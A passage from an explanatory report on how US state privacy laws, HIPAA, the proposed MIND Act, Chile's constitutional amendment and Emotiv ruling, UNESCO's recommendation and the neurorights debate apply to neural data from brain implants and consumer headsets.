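At least six US states now name neural data, or a similar category of data, in their privacy laws. Most of the details in the table come from Victory (2025), *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*. The details of the two 2026 laws come from Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

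| State | In force | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Covers neural data only if someone uses them, or intends to, for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Extra protection applies only when a business uses the data to infer a person's characteristics |
| Montana | October 2025 | Duties fall only on organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data |
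| Connecticut | July 2026 | Covers the brain and spinal cord but not other nerves |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Usually applies only to companies with data on at least 10,000 people in the state |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Usually applies only to companies with sensitive data on at least 3,000 people in the state |

Whether a law applies depends more on these limits than on the label "neural data." In Colorado, matching one recording to another could count as identification, but turning Lin's signals into sentences would not. In California, software that estimated whether she was depressed would infer a characteristic, while a decoder that only displayed her words might not. Connecticut's definition clearly fits a brain implant but leaves out a wristband that reads nerve signals sent to the muscles.

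Most of these laws also leave out much medical data. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware and Vermont exempt information that the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal medical privacy law, already covers. The briefing note *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) describes the state laws as protecting consumers who buy and use neurotechnology, which fits a meditation headband better than an implant. HIPAA also limits disclosure, so a patient whom the state laws don't cover may still have some protection.

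HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that it doesn't reach a manufacturer that sells directly to consumers without involving any of them. An implant always involves a hospital, but its maker could also collect data through an app under a separate agreement with the patient. Bettelheim treats it as an open question whether HIPAA applies to implants at all. An American patient can ask the hospital which recordings it considers covered by HIPAA and which law covers the maker's copy.

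Vermont's law requires consent and lets a company use neural data only as "reasonably necessary" for the purpose it collected them for. That test has a weakness the PIPL shares. Cooley thinks a company could credibly argue that training its own AI to improve the same product meets the test, and that it might try to stretch the test by announcing broad purposes at the start. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Delaware's limits on sales will be stricter from 2027. A company will be able to sell sensitive data only if the person consents and the sale is strictly necessary for a product they asked for, and it will have to keep a record of the consent for five years.

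*Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (CalMatters, August 2026) reported that California was moving to regulate neurotechnology further, so more state rules may follow.

No U.S. federal law specifically protects neural data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company selling recordings it promised to keep private. Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC must proceed case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

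The proposed MIND Act would not immediately fill that gap. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the bill in September 2025, and its full text is in the Congressional Record (2025). It would give the FTC a year and $10 million to study neural data and recommend rules. The study would cover international transfers, foreign investment in BCI companies, the sale of recordings in a bankruptcy and support for implant users after a trial. The bill would place no new duties on companies or hospitals, but it would eventually bar federal agencies from buying or operating neurotechnology in ways that broke guidance based on the study.

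Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May 2026 that the bill had not advanced and probably would not in an election year. In August, Platt still described it as a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't distinguish between medical and consumer devices, so it could in principle cover an implant, although its first major test involved a headset.

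Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv. The company stored his recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without paying for a licence. Emotiv argued that it used only anonymised data for research and that he had accepted its terms. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data. It held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use the recordings for research, even after anonymising them. It also told the health and customs authorities to check whether the headset and its handling of data complied with Chilean law.

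The decision is evidence that a court can protect a user against a foreign company. Customs' involvement matters because a country that can't seize a server abroad can still stop a product at its border. But the court relied on existing law about research on people as well as on the constitution, so the case doesn't show that Girardi needed the amendment to win. The case also concerned one consumer headset, whereas blocking imports of an implant could leave existing patients without spare parts.

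### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require informed consent and take particular care with children. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. It also covers non-brain data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer a mental state.

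China is a member of UNESCO, but UNESCO recommendations, unlike treaties, are not legally binding. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put a new recommendation before their competent authorities within a year, and UNESCO can ask them to report on what they have done. It can't fine a country that does nothing, and Lin could not sue her hospital for ignoring the recommendation. The recommendation could still help her if the hospital's ethics committee adopted its principles or a contract referred to them. American support is uncertain, since the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

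### The case for a new right to mental privacy

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno made the best-known case for new rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). They proposed rights to cognitive liberty (the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology), mental privacy, mental integrity (protection from harmful interference with the mind), and psychological continuity (protection of a person's sense of identity).

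Ienca and Andorno begin their argument for mental privacy with the limits of ordinary privacy law, which mostly governs information after someone has recorded or disclosed it. People can usually keep a thought private by not expressing it, but they can't choose which brain activity an electrode picks up. They therefore want to protect brain activity before anyone turns it into data. The traces of silent counting that Kunz and colleagues found give this argument some support. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Colorado's lawmakers similarly found that collecting neural data inherently involves involuntary disclosure.

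Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who helped found the Neurorights Foundation, supports a longer list that includes fair access to enhancement and protection from biased algorithms. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), he and his colleagues proposed keeping neural data private by default and strictly regulating their sale, much as countries ban the sale of organs. That could stop a patient from selling her own recordings. Recordings are not fully comparable to organs, because a patient who sells a copy keeps the original, but in both cases someone who needs money may feel pressure to sell.

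People can support neurorights without wanting to slow medical implants. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay that favours AI-enabled implants, argues that neurorights could forbid compulsory brain monitoring while letting patients use implants to regain speech or movement under strict consent rules.

### The objection that existing law is enough

Critics of new neurorights reply that existing law already protects the important interests. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers privacy and freedom of thought, and both the GDPR and the PIPL apply to implant recordings as health information. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022) for developing existing rights instead of adding new ones on the assumption that the brain is legally exceptional. A new right could weaken an existing one if a government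 argued that the existing right had never covered brain data.

Critics also question treating neural data separately from other personal data. Victory points out that heart rate, breathing and speech patterns can reveal as much about a person's emotions as a brain recording. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) agrees that neural data needs protection but considers this far from enough, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. This is a good reason not to base all protection on brain data, but Solove does not think current law is adequate and wants lawmakers to rethink how they regulate personal data as a whole.

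The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) proposes regulating how neural data is used, partly so that new laws don't hold back basic research. Davis Wright Tremaine discusses another option, a fiduciary duty, which would require a company to act in its users' interests whatever its terms of service say. That would suit implant users, who can't easily switch products when the terms change. Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that such a duty would conflict with technology companies' duties to their shareholders.

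The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy", but Cooley reports that lawmakers removed every enforceable privacy rule from the bill before passing it. Vermont's other new law adds neural data to a list of sensitive data, requires consent and lets the attorney general take companies to court. If a headset company sold a user's recordings without permission, only this second law would help, once it takes effect.

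For implant recordings held by a hospital or company, the critics have the better argument, because a right to mental privacy would not by itself settle the status of anonymous data and trained models or improve enforcement. The right could add more protection against governments, since consumer privacy laws mainly bind businesses. A European patient could bring a claim about state access to the European Court of Human Rights, but Lin has no comparable court. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution.

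Bettelheim cites a US Government Accountability Office warning that new laws giving patients more control over their data could limit developers' ability to improve decoders. Bans on particular uses would avoid much of this problem. Under the MIND Act, the FTC would recommend uses that should be illegal even with consent. A ban on employers demanding brain recordings, for example, would not stop a hospital from using such recordings to help the next patient speak.
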